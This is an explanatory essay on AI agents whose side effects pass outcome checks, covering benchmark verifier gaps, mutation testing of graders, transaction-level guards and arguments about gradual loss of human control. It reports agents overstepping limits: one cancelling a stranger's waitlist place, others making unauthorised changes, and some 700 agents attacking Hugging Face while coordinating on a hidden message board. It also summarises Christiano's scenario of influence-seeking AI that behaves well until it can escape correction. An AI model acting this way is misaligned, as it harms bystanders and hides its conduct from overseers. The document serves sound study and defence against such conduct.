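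Credit bureaus are an example of companies with a target for closing cases. The CFPB generally expects a final response within 60 days, and companies met its time limits for 99.6% of complaints in 2025. Yet Experian had taken nearly the full 60 days on average since early 2023. The CFPB also found that the bureaus sent some nearly identical responses more than 1,000 times. A stock reply may be correct for a common problem, but the timeliness figure doesn't measure whether a reply is correct or evasive.

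*Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic* (Rijo, 2026) examines an essay by Kishan Chetan, an executive at Salesforce, which sells customer service software. Chetan argues that a person might ask about a late delivery once, while an agent told to monitor it could call every few hours until the order ships. Each call would be real, and the agent would be following its instructions, but the customer would learn nothing new from most of the calls.

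The scenario is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Rijo found no survey, sample or call volume behind the forecast, and none of the essay's eight links led to a study. Salesforce also sells the remedy it proposes, which is to have a company's own agents answer incoming agents.

The agents' unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* provide a little independent support, but not all were extra tickets, and the agents ran in a test environment. Neither source measures how many needless tickets agents open at real help desks.

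### Automated sales email

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, collects evidence on cold emails (unsolicited sales messages) in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*. The strongest evidence is research from Columbia University, which found that AI had generated 51% of spam by April 2025.

That figure measures who or what wrote the spam. It doesn't show that the total grew, because AI-written messages could have replaced human-written ones one for one. Spam also includes fraud and other junk, and a salesperson's message to a possible customer may be neither.

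There is better evidence that sales emails now take less time to write. At a cybersecurity company in California, AI cut the drafting time from 15 minutes to 45 seconds per email, so eight hours of drafting produces 640 emails instead of 32. The figure covers one company and comes from the trade publication *Selling Power*, so other firms may save less time.

Independent data on replies and complaints is much weaker. Narayanan lists a blog post that gives a reply rate of about 5% and a 23% drop in the share of emails opened, but warns that none of its figures can be traced to an original source. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how recipients react.

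Even an accurate count of replies would be ambiguous, for the same reason as the count of complaints. Suppose recipients answer 10% of the 32 emails sent by the slower method and 1% of the 640 sent by the faster one. Replies double from about 3 to about 6, so a salesperson judged on replies would prefer the faster method. But the number of recipients who don't answer rises from about 29 to 634. Some of the replies may be requests to stop, like Guido van Rossum's answer to the AI Village, and a simple count would include them as successes.

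The best independent data in the collection is on cover letters, which are a similar kind of pitch to sales emails. Cui, Dias and Ye studied 5 million cover letters that freelancers sent to clients on Freelancer.com. According to Narayanan's summary, using AI raised the chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the client called back fell by 51%. Clients relied more on the freelancer's work history because the letters had become less useful to them. These clients had advertised a job, so they may have been more tolerant than people who receive cold emails.

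### Lost friction or a faulty check

Narayanan uses such cases to argue more broadly that organisations relied on effort as a filter, often without planning to. Writing a tailored letter took time, so the letter showed that its sender was interested and could write. AI removes most of that effort, so recipients get many more letters that look equally serious. Narayanan lists 50 types of interaction, including complaint letters, support tickets, information requests and contributions to open-source software.

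On this view, faulty verification is a minor part of the problem. A tenant with a weak claim files it because filing is easy and winning would bring money, even though nobody has told the tenant that filing alone counts as success. Curl's bounty supports this, since false reports kept arriving even though the project paid only for confirmed flaws.

The cases differ in whether an agent satisfied any check:

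| Case | Who produced the message | Check involved |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village thank-you emails | Agents | The agents' own proof that they had sent each email |
| US credit-report complaints | Consumers, credit repair firms and an unknown number of AI tools | An online form that requires a verified email address and a statement that the complaint is true |
| German social court claims | People using chatbots | No check of an agent's work |
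| Brazilian disability claims | People using AI-generated medical certificates | A request for medical evidence, which a forged certificate is meant to satisfy |
| Freelancers' cover letters | People using AI | No formal check, only the client's judgement |
| Chetan's delivery calls | A hypothetical agent | The instruction to keep checking the order |

Only the AI Village emails clearly involve real agents that passed a check on their own work and produced something unwanted. The CFPB's form checks submissions, but passing it only gets a complaint into the system, and there is no count of how many agents have done so. The Brazilian certificates are fabricated evidence, which calls for checking the document with the doctor or clinic. For most complaints, court claims and cover letters, the better explanation is that they have become easier to produce.

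The distinction affects what an operator can fix. A company can stop rewarding its own agents for sent emails, but this will not reduce the complaints it receives from people who use a chatbot. To reduce those, it has to change how it accepts or processes complaints, or fix the problems behind them.

The two causes can also make each other worse, because easier drafting lets a salesperson or agent with a bad target send many more unwanted messages in a day.

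## How serious the harm can become

An agent can pass an outcome check even if it created a duplicate ticket or wiped a mail account, but these side effects don't deserve the same amount of checking. The right amount depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the side effect, how many people it affects, and whether the requester can see the harm.

An operator can safely look for duplicate tickets after the agent has acted, because a technician can close one in seconds. Nobody can unsend an email that a stranger has read, so a later check can only prevent the next one. Effects that nobody can undo therefore need a check before the agent acts.

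Checking is more worthwhile when an error affects more people. Suppose an agent gets 4% of its actions wrong, and a reviewer who catches every error needs one minute per action. A wrong ticket wastes 5 minutes of a technician's time, so reviewing a ticket saves 0.2 minutes on average, less than the minute the review takes. A wrong email to 500 people wastes perhaps 30 seconds for each of them, or 250 minutes in total, so reviewing a mailing saves 10 minutes on average.

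This counts each error only once. An agent with a faulty instruction repeats the error until somebody notices. One wrong ticket a day wastes 10 minutes if the technician complains after two days, and about 15 hours if nobody notices for six months. Harm that the requester can't see therefore needs more checking than the size of a single error would justify.

| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | People touched | Can the requester see the harm? | Reasonable checking |
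|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate ticket | Yes | One technician | Yes, in the ticket system | Review a sample afterwards |
| Unsolicited email to a stranger | No | One recipient | Only if the recipient replies | Approval before sending |
| Reset of a mail account | No | The owner and everyone who writes to it | Only if the requester is the owner | The owner's approval first |
| Security alert about a trivial flaw | Hardly, once people have acted on it | Everyone who runs the software | Rarely | Review by someone who knows the software and its users |

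### The waiting list for a fitness class

A case from Australia is hard to place in such a table because the agent gained something for its user by taking it from someone else. Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an agent to book him into sold-out fitness classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a person's accounts. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported the story in August 2026. The events took place in April, according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a BBC report republished by SigmaLive.

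The agent first booked classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him up. The agent tried cancelling the first person's entry, which worked and moved Bird up to third. The booking software checked permissions when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled, according to Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym*. When Bird asked the agent to reverse the change, it replied, "I can't add them back."

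The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, describes the loss as a place on a waiting list. The BBC report calls it a booking, but the agent's message refers to "waitlist position #1", so a stranger lost first place in the queue, not a confirmed place in the class. Men's Fitness adds that this person would have had to rejoin at the back. It is not known whether they got into the class.

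The ASD notice repeats ABC's report and does not independently confirm it. The story rests on Bird's account and the messages he exchanged with the agent. Many readers doubted the story because of his job, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, and he later deleted his blog post about it. The software provider would not discuss the details.

If the account is right, the agent's work would have passed a check of Bird's position despite the harm, because he asked to move up and did. Comparing the whole list before and after would have shown the missing entry, but a customer may not have access to that list. Bird learned of the cancellation only because the agent told him.

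Bird's request was part of the problem, because someone can move up a waiting list only if a person ahead leaves or loses their place. Unless somebody dropped out, the agent could not give Bird what he wanted without wronging another member. The agent also described the cancellation as a test, but on a live system, a successful test of whether it can remove another member actually removes that person. Any approval step therefore has to come before the test. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve other users.

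The advance bookings got less attention but may have affected more people. If Bird kept them, each took a scarce place before other members were allowed to book. Those members would have found the class full and had no reason to complain. The gym could easily have reversed the bookings, but only if someone had noticed them.

### Christiano's argument for catastrophe

One lost place in a queue is a small harm, and Bird could see what had gone wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how society might gradually lose the ability to notice and correct such errors.

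The argument starts from the premise that trial and error requires a quick way to measure success. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't learn this way, because there is no quick way to measure whether the advice was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that people can measure easily.

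Institutions already pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can count complaints more easily than it can measure safety. An automated system that tries to lower the count may help at first, but Christiano expects it to eventually hide failures and suppress complaints, including those that would have revealed the problem.

Christiano accepts that for a while people will notice problems, improve the measures and add restrictions. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out fixes by reasoning, so they find them by trial and error too, and judge them by yet another measure. Eventually the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals works against large reforms. Meanwhile people may really be getting richer, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

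In the ticket example, a manager who discovers useless tickets can stop counting tickets and ask the technicians which ones helped. If agents later open the tickets, do the repairs and summarise the feedback, the manager has no independent source, and a new target would depend on the same agents.

The second half of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that seek influence. They would behave well while that gained them influence, and might stop once so many automated systems could fail together that people could not recover. This danger is different from worthless effects, but it might come without a clear warning. If people stop every small failure early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a strong response.

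### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests. One reason is deliberate control through votes, strikes and boycotts. They think these systems' dependence on people to function may matter more, though it is less visible. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to educate workers and keep their cooperation, while one funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

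If AI takes over most work, this dependence weakens everywhere. Strikes lose their force when employers have replacements, as do boycotts when consumers have little money. Rescuing one part of society can also weaken another. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

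Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on Christiano's faulty measures, because it applies even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. David Duvenaud, a co-author, tells Rob Wiblin in an interview that competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. Better checks on individual agents would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome.

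The case rests mostly on historical comparisons and economic reasoning. For instance, the comparison with oil states supports the claim that governments respond to whoever funds them, but even oil states need people to staff their offices and armies. The paper describes a world in which states would not need those people, and no country has yet been in that position.

### Complaints, markets and courts

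The cases in earlier sections support a more hopeful view. A ban followed complaints about the AI Village's emails within about a day, curl's overloaded maintainers changed their rules, and many governments facing floods of requests had already responded. Jedlička (2026) argues more generally in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised opposition and changes in public attitudes.

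This overstates the gap. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, and Christiano expects popular demands for reform. They doubt that resistance would succeed, partly because a country that restrained AI could fall behind its rivals. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

The economist Robin Hanson objects on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Economists have long studied what people lose when they hire agents whose knowledge and actions they can't fully observe. They typically assume in their models that agents are perfectly rational, and still find only modest losses. Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. An AI that produced twice as much value would then waste about twice as much, and its users would still be better off. He also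 doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer ministers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal-agent model suggests that the losses stay modest because the employer knows what the unmeasured work is worth and can drop the bonus. Christiano describes people who no longer know this. Carlier and Davidson examined in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* whether such models can settle the dispute over how serious the harm can become. The models rarely include agents smarter than the people who hire them, and their results depend heavily on the exact assumptions, so they are weak evidence either way.

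In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), Stuart Armstrong points out that advisers sometimes depose the rulers they serve, a kind of loss that economic models seldom cover. A commenter on the post suggested comparing how often child and adult rulers are deposed. If the rates were similar, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser might not add much danger.

Markets and courts can also correct bad measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) recommend resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risks. A later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes resilience as spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier. It also argues that companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation before a new AI capability affects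 the economy. Those delays would give institutions time to find mistakes.

BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* gives self-driving cars as an example of a market that rewards caution, contrasting Waymo's focus on safety with the struggles of Uber and Tesla. A car crash is easy to see, but it is harder for a customer to tell whether a support agent's stock reply was the best available answer, so competition may correct poor replies more slowly.

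*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. Persuasion matters more here, because customers, voters and judges can correct a system only if it can't easily talk them out of their objections.

### The largest incident so far

No known case is nearly as serious as the catastrophe that Christiano or Kulveit and colleagues describe. The break-in at Hugging Face was far more serious than the gym case, though it was an attack and not a worthless effect. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face took days to detect the attack, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible.

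Both sides can cite the events around the attack. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents had been sharing methods and passwords on a makeshift message board. OpenAI staff, unaware of the board, accidentally wiped it while dealing with a server outage, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. However, the outside victim's discovery led to a response that OpenAI's own monitoring had not. Once the attack was public, OpenAI slowed some of its research and said it was strengthening its safeguards. Tuquero also reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and that 14 others joined a letter asking the company to preserve its records.

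The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against either argument, because under both a long period of apparent prosperity could come first. It is better evidence about the harm from today's worthless emails and tickets, which recipients can usually still recognise and refuse.

### What would change the balance

Much of the disagreement is about whether people will keep a source of information that the automated systems don't control. An operator can test this on a small scale by having people call a random sample of customers and comparing their answers with the satisfaction scores the support agents report. If the scores keep rising while more of the customers called say their problems aren't solved, and complaints don't increase, that supports Christiano's view. If complaints rise soon after the service gets worse, the usual means of correction are working.

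*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also differs from Christiano on how quickly people could repair these problems. It asks why people couldn't respond as the problems emerge, whereas in an AI takeover or coup the first clear sign may come too late. Repairs that held for years would support this view. Christiano's view would gain support if each new rule stopped working sooner than the last and people needed AI to understand why. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, he later imagined a society that handles AI more competently than he expects and still ends up worse off than he expects. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on these points, so it is deliberately pessimistic.

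Hanson's claim about losses is easier to test. Each time a company adopts a more capable model, it could have independent reviewers estimate what share of its agents' work is worthless to its recipients. A steady or falling share would fit Hanson's claim, while a share that rose with capability would count against it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how well democratic processes still influence policy. AI's share alone would not show whether people are losing control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, much as a good lawyer helps a client. Better evidence would be whether elections, strikes and boycotts still change what governments and companies do as AI's share grows.

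## Checking that nothing else changed

Many unrequested changes leave a mark in records the operator can read. A program can catch them without judging their value, provided that someone has written down what the task was allowed to change. The check has five steps:

1. Before the run, record the state of everything the agent can affect.
2. List the changes the task permits, and how many of each.
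3. After the run, record the state again and find every record that is new, missing or different.
4. Count the new records of each kind and compare the counts with the list.
5. Fail the run if the list leaves any difference unexplained.

For the broken printer, the list might permit one new normal-priority ticket about the third-floor printer and one automatic notification to the IT desk. It would also name the fields to ignore, such as the ticket number and creation time. If the agent opens the ticket twice, every field of the second copy matches the list, so only the count in step 4 reveals the duplicate.

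Pysklo and colleagues apply this check to all 224 tasks in Agent-Diff. In one task on the file-storage service Box, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. The expected changes are one deleted file and one updated file. A single unexplained difference reduces the task's score to zero, so an agent that makes eight of ten expected changes but also deletes an unrelated file gets no credit. Nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 without documentation for the services. Both unfinished work and side effects lower these scores, so they don't measure how common side effects are.

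Someone other than the agent has to supply the list. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent deriving the approved outcome from its own actions is only vouching for itself.

The comparison also has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. Microsoft's ThinkingBox does this by giving each attempt its own session and a fresh copy of the same starting records. Building a copy of a company's software is expensive, and the copy goes out of date. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* proposes working inside the real application instead, using a database mechanism that isolates the agent's changes so a program can score them.

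### The fourth payment request

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated versions of everyday apps. In one task, the user has paid for a work dinner and wants the agent to request money on Venmo from each coworker who hasn't yet paid their share. Three coworkers still owe money, so the correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last call, which sent one coworker a second request and a second notification, and the task's tests still passed.

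The tests check which tables changed, that the agent neither edited nor deleted any existing request, and that the new requests match the expected shares, but they don't count the requests. To compare the shares, they build a lookup table with one entry per receiver. Suppose the three people owe $20, $25 and $30. A second $30 request to the third person overwrites that person's entry with the same amount. The table still has three correct entries, so the tests miss the duplicate.

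The tests for a task that asks the agent to add songs to a queue have a similar gap. They compare sets of songs, and a set contains each song only once, however often the agent added it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also defines unauthorised changes using sets, as the writes the agent made minus those the user authorised, so a second, identical reply to the same email would apparently not be counted. That benchmark's rates may therefore leave out some exact duplicates. A multiset avoids the problem because it records how many times each item occurs.

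### Planting errors in correct runs

Abrich found the duplicate with a form of mutation testing. In ordinary mutation testing, programmers put faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. Abrich instead took each benchmark's own solution, edited the agent's actions by hand, ran the edited version and checked the result with the unmodified verifier. The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates) and tasks from WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents use a browser to fill in forms and place orders in the business software ServiceNow.

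A pass counted as a false positive only after a separate check confirmed the wrong effect. For AppWorld, this check compared the number of rows written to each table with the number in the correct run. For the WorkArena forms, it read back the saved record.

| Planted error | AppWorld runs passed | WorkArena runs passed | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 9 of 93 | None |
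| Unrequested change | 39 of 48 | 36 of 36 | 6 in AppWorld, 36 in WorkArena |
| Correct run of a nearly identical task | 0 of 43 | 0 of 75 | None |

The nine WorkArena passes in the first row were harmless, because the field Abrich left blank already had the right default value. In 33 of the 39 AppWorld passes in the second row, repeating the last action wrote nothing more to the database, as when an agent likes a song it has already liked. Repeating the action had a countable effect in only 15 runs. The tests rejected 9 of those and passed the other 6, which were the three variants of the dinner task and the three variants of the song-queue task.

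WorkArena has a defence against unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, and the verifier fails the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When Abrich called the verifier once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

Abrich had scheduled 84 such runs, each paired with a correct one. Of the other 48 pairs, 27 failed a check on the test set-up and 21 stopped because the extra field was hidden or locked. The valid runs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms.

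The software that runs WorkArena normally calls the verifier after every step. One step can contain several actions, so an agent that fills in the last field and submits the form in the same step still gets only the late check. To see what more frequent grading would catch, Abrich called the verifier after every field:

| When the agent filled in the extra field | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | All failed |
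| Last, in a drop-down menu | 4 | All failed |
| Last, in a text field or a link to another record | 8 | All received full reward |

This is likely because a browser reports a new menu choice immediately but reports new text only when the cursor leaves the field. If the text field comes last, the cursor doesn't leave it until the click that submits the form, and the page load then erases the flag.

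Both gaps were easy to close. For the dinner task, Abrich added a test requiring exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. For the song queue, the new test required the queue to grow by exactly the requested number. These tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task writers already recommends counting this way. In WorkArena, a modified verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

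Thirteen earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests also passed the new ones. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music as well as adding songs to the queue. Neither version of the tests detected this, because counting songs can reveal only extra songs.

### Full reward for the duplicate

Three published methods train on a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes all three variants of the dinner task. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, and Entropy-Preserving RL uses the share of tests that pass as the reward. ProCredit adds a bonus for progress, which it also computes from the tests. The duplicate run and the correct run both pass all four tests, so each method would give them the same maximum reward. The song-queue task is in a separate set, which four methods use to choose which version of a trained model to keep.

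This matters only if agents send duplicates. Abrich looked through AppWorld's published runs from 2024 and found 249 that created a payment request. In 29 of them the agent repeated an identical call, possibly to retry after an unclear response, and in 6 of those 29 the database held two identical new requests. All 29 runs failed, so no repeated call led to an undeserved pass. Nine of them failed at least partly because their tests did count requests.

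### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit does not estimate how often verifiers pass side effects. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the finding that verifiers missed extra changes but caught omissions partly reflects where Abrich looked. Variants of the same template almost always get the same verdict, so the six AppWorld false positives are closer to two findings than six. Abrich trained no model, so it is unknown whether training would lead an agent to exploit either gap.

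Abrich also founded and runs a company that develops automation software, including tools that check whether an action had its intended effect. Abrich therefore has an interest in showing that such checks are needed, but the code and evidence are public, and a script recomputes the reported counts.

Sun found a similar pattern in a separate study, an August 2026 preprint that Abrich summarises. Sun altered the final records of correct runs in three benchmarks and reran the official verifiers, which rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task, in a benchmark called ToolSandbox. Sun's AppWorld sample contained no such changes, so the verifiers' good record there doesn't contradict Abrich's result. Zhang and colleagues later used a different method and found the same weakness in ToolSandbox, whose own checks accepted an extra reminder in all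 12 runs.

In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about AppWorld. They compared a sample of 300 runs with the stored evidence and found that the evidence fully supported the reported success rate of 73.3%. For AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the reported rate was 61.0%, but records were missing and the true rate could have been anywhere from 15.9% to 65.9%. Gao and Zhou checked whether the evidence supported each reported success, but a run can complete its task and still change something else.

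*Task Success Is Not Enough* provides better evidence of how often agents do this. Two of the models it tested, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, met the user's goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs. Yet DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Checking only the goal would have missed this difference. The gap between the two models is more informative than either rate, because newer models have replaced both and the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into such changes.

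### Blocking a change before it takes effect

When a comparison fails in a benchmark, the agent loses a point, but in a live system the unwanted change has already happened by the time the comparison finds it. EffectMatch, which Zhang and colleagues built, runs the comparison just before the database makes a change permanent.

In the paper's example, an agent has permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The application first records the approved outcome: the invoice's status changes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes. EffectMatch then runs the agent's command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel as a whole. Suppose an automatic rule in the database reacts to the payment by adding a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch records both changes and compares them with the approved outcome. Because the notification is not part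 of that outcome, EffectMatch cancels the transaction and the invoice stays pending. It also saves the decision, which stops later steps from treating the invoice as paid.

Checking the agent's command in advance would not have helped, because the application had approved that exact command. Zhang and colleagues tested a guard that checks commands this way on three database tasks in which hidden rules added a row, removed a row or changed a value. The guard let through all 27 faulty runs, and EffectMatch stopped all of them.

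On 12 business tasks, the researchers wrote the approved outcomes themselves before the run, using only the request, the starting records and the business rules. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 faulty ones. Of 36 runs with a repeated action, it accepted the 27 that still ended in the approved state and rejected the other 9. A simpler rule, which cancelled the run after any tool error, accepted all 9 faulty runs and blocked 12 good ones.

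A larger test on 206 tasks was just as successful, but it took the approved outcome from an earlier correct run. It therefore tests the comparison when the right answer is already known, and in practice much of the work is producing that answer for every new request. The team also tried EffectMatch with live agents on six tasks, without planting any faults. The agents reached the approved state in all 108 runs, so the experiment shows that the system can let good work through, but not that it catches mistakes agents make on their own. Even then, three runs failed to save correct work until the researchers fixed how EffectMatch handled the end of a run.

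On 18 local tasks, the comparison itself added about a thousandth of a second, excluding the delay of contacting a remote service.

The more serious limit is that many services can't hold a change for inspection before it takes effect. When the researchers used GitHub, EffectMatch could read an issue back afterwards, detect that its title was wrong and stop the next step, but the wrong title stayed in place. An ordinary email also can't be taken back once the agent sends it. An operator could let the agent write only drafts, and have a separate program compare them with the permitted list before sending any.

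### Testing your own verifier

Operators can use Abrich's method on their own checks. They need a system they can reset, a run they know to be correct and a way to read the records without relying on the verifier. They then edit the run, one error at a time, and see whether the verdict changes as it should. For the printer ticket, the edits might include these:

| Edit to the correct run | Right verdict |
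|---|---|
| Report a ticket but open none | Fail |
| Name the second floor | Fail |
| Open the same ticket twice | Fail |
| Also raise the priority of somebody else's ticket | Fail |
| Fill in an extra text field just before submitting | Fail |
| Look up the printer's model before opening the ticket | Pass |
| Leave the priority blank, where "normal" is the default | Pass |

The last two edits test whether the verifier is too strict. Microsoft warns against requiring a fixed sequence of actions, because an agent may sensibly skip a lookup or repeat one after an error.

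Before blaming the verifier for a wrong pass, the operator should confirm that the planted error took effect. In a related case, Abrich had to withdraw nine WorkArena false positives because the program that ran the edits shared its settings with the verifier and had overwritten the serial number the verifier expected. With the original number in place, the verifier would have failed those nine records. None of the automatic checks detected the fault, and Abrich found it later by reading the code.

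A verifier can also damage the records it is meant to check. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined the code that grades τ-bench. The grader resets the database, carries out the correct solution in it to determine the expected final state, and leaves it that way. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which records the agent's result first. But Chen's software graded each run again after the session had ended, and so compared the correct solution with itself. The measured success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

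Chen's tests for such faults are simple enough to copy. A run must fail if the agent does nothing, or if it says the right words without changing the records. The reference solution must pass. Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the records unchanged, and the order in which runs are graded must not affect the verdicts. Chen then planted seven kinds of fault in graders, and the tests detected 54 of 57 distinguishable cases, with no false alarms on the repaired grader.

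Someone other than the verifier's author should write some of the errors. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested their grading system on deliberately corrupted records of agents' runs. It accepted none of the 26 that testers had designed from the grading rules alone, but caught only 25 of another 39 that came from outside the project. Simple checks of the logs caught 4, so the system was still much better, but the 26 easy cases had overstated how well it worked.

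A check may find no problems only because it tested the wrong things. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, wrote rules for what agents' tools should do and a program that tested the tools against them. In a small artificial example, automatic edits to the tools produced 229 real changes in behaviour, and the program missed 225. For 119 of those, no rule covered the change. For another 86, a suitable rule existed, but no test created the conditions in which the fault would show. The remaining 20 crashed the program. An operator who plants errors to test a check should record why each one was missed, because a missing rule and a missing test need different repairs.

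### What a strict comparison costs

A strict comparison fails good runs unless it excludes harmless differences. Timestamps and record numbers change with every run, so the people who write the checks list them as fields to ignore. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed these lists by hand for every task.

Ignoring a field can also mean missing a real error in it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of how well models use tools, skips any value that its software marks as internal, including the folder the agent is working in. According to *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), an agent that moves to the wrong folder therefore loses no points unless a later action exposes the mistake.

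The permitted list has to include legitimate notifications. In the dinner task, each correct payment request also notifies the coworker, so a list that allowed only three requests would fail the correct run. Whoever writes the list has to know everything the software does by itself and judge which effects matter. Kovalenko and Redchych had two people and two language models label 49 functions that change data, marking those whose effects reach other people or can't be undone. Both models labelled filing a support ticket as reaching the support staff, but neither of the people did.

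Many tasks have more than one good result. If the manager asks for a meeting "some time on Tuesday", comparing the result with a single saved end state would fail every agent that picked another free hour. The list can state conditions instead, such as one new meeting, on Tuesday, at a time when everyone is free. In one shopping test, EffectMatch checked the number of items in the cart but ignored their order. To check wording, ThinkingBox asks a model judge one narrow question, such as whether the reply says that a quiet room is subject to availability. Asking the judge to find all side effects would be riskier, since in one benchmark the judge that caught the most identified only 24.1% of them.

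The right result can also change while the agent works. In one of Kadu and colleagues' tasks, an agent approves an insurance claim for the amount claimed minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit. Suppose the claim is for $900 and the deductible is $100. With a limit of $1,000, the right amount is $800, but it falls to $700 if the insurer cuts the limit to $700 before the agent approves the claim. A verifier that compares the result with an end state saved at the start would then fail an agent that noticed the cut and pass one that missed it. The verifier has to calculate the right result from the records as they stood when the agent acted.

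Comparing two snapshots also misses actions that leave no trace in the second. An agent could delete a file and recreate it, or send an email and then remove it from the Sent folder. Catching this requires a log of every action. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the logged actions of 11 models on the Berkeley leaderboard and penalised unnecessary ones, such as repeated writes and unrequested deletions. The ranking hardly changed, but the top model lost 14.5 points for unrequested destructive actions.

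### Exact results that nobody needed

Even with a complete log and a perfect list, the comparison would pass the correctly worded ticket for a printer that a technician has already replaced. EffectMatch would classify that outcome as exact and save it.

Counting tickets doesn't help when the requested number is wrong. If the manager asks for ten tickets, the list allows ten, however many of them are useless. An eleventh ticket would fail the check, even if it were the only one about a printer that was still broken.

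## Avoiding duplicates when an agent retries

Comparing records before and after a run can catch a duplicate email only after it has gone out. Many duplicates come from agents trying to do the job properly. Suppose the office manager asks an agent to email everyone on the third floor that the printer is out of order, and to finish only when the email is in the Sent folder. The agent asks the mail service to send it, but the request times out before an answer arrives. The agent looks in the Sent folder, finds nothing and sends the email again. Then the first request, which was only slow, also goes through, and everyone gets two copies.

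The agent resends the email to get proof that it went out, not to game the check, and resending is the surest way to get that proof. If the first request never arrived, an agent that stops has no proof. If the request was only slow, resending produces two emails, but a verifier that doesn't count copies still passes the result, so resending never lowers the agent's score. The AI Village's Law M would create the same incentive to resend whenever the Sent folder was slow to update.

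*REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, explains that making an action happen exactly once is harder than making it happen at most once or at least once. A program can easily do the first of these easier tasks by sending the request only once, and the second by resending it until it gets confirmation.

Email servers were sending duplicates on retry decades before AI agents. Partridge (1988), in *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, explains that a sending server marks the end of a message with a line containing a single dot, then waits for the receiving server to confirm. Some receiving servers looked up everyone on a mailing list before confirming, which could take minutes. If the sender timed out, it had to send the message again, even though the receiving server had already accepted it. Partridge thought this might be the second most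 common cause of duplicate messages on the internet.

### How often agents send twice

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. A ledger that the agents couldn't see recorded every effect. Li made selected requests fail in one of twelve ways and graded 25,930 runs. The table gives results for the six strongest models.

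| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | A server error | 8% |
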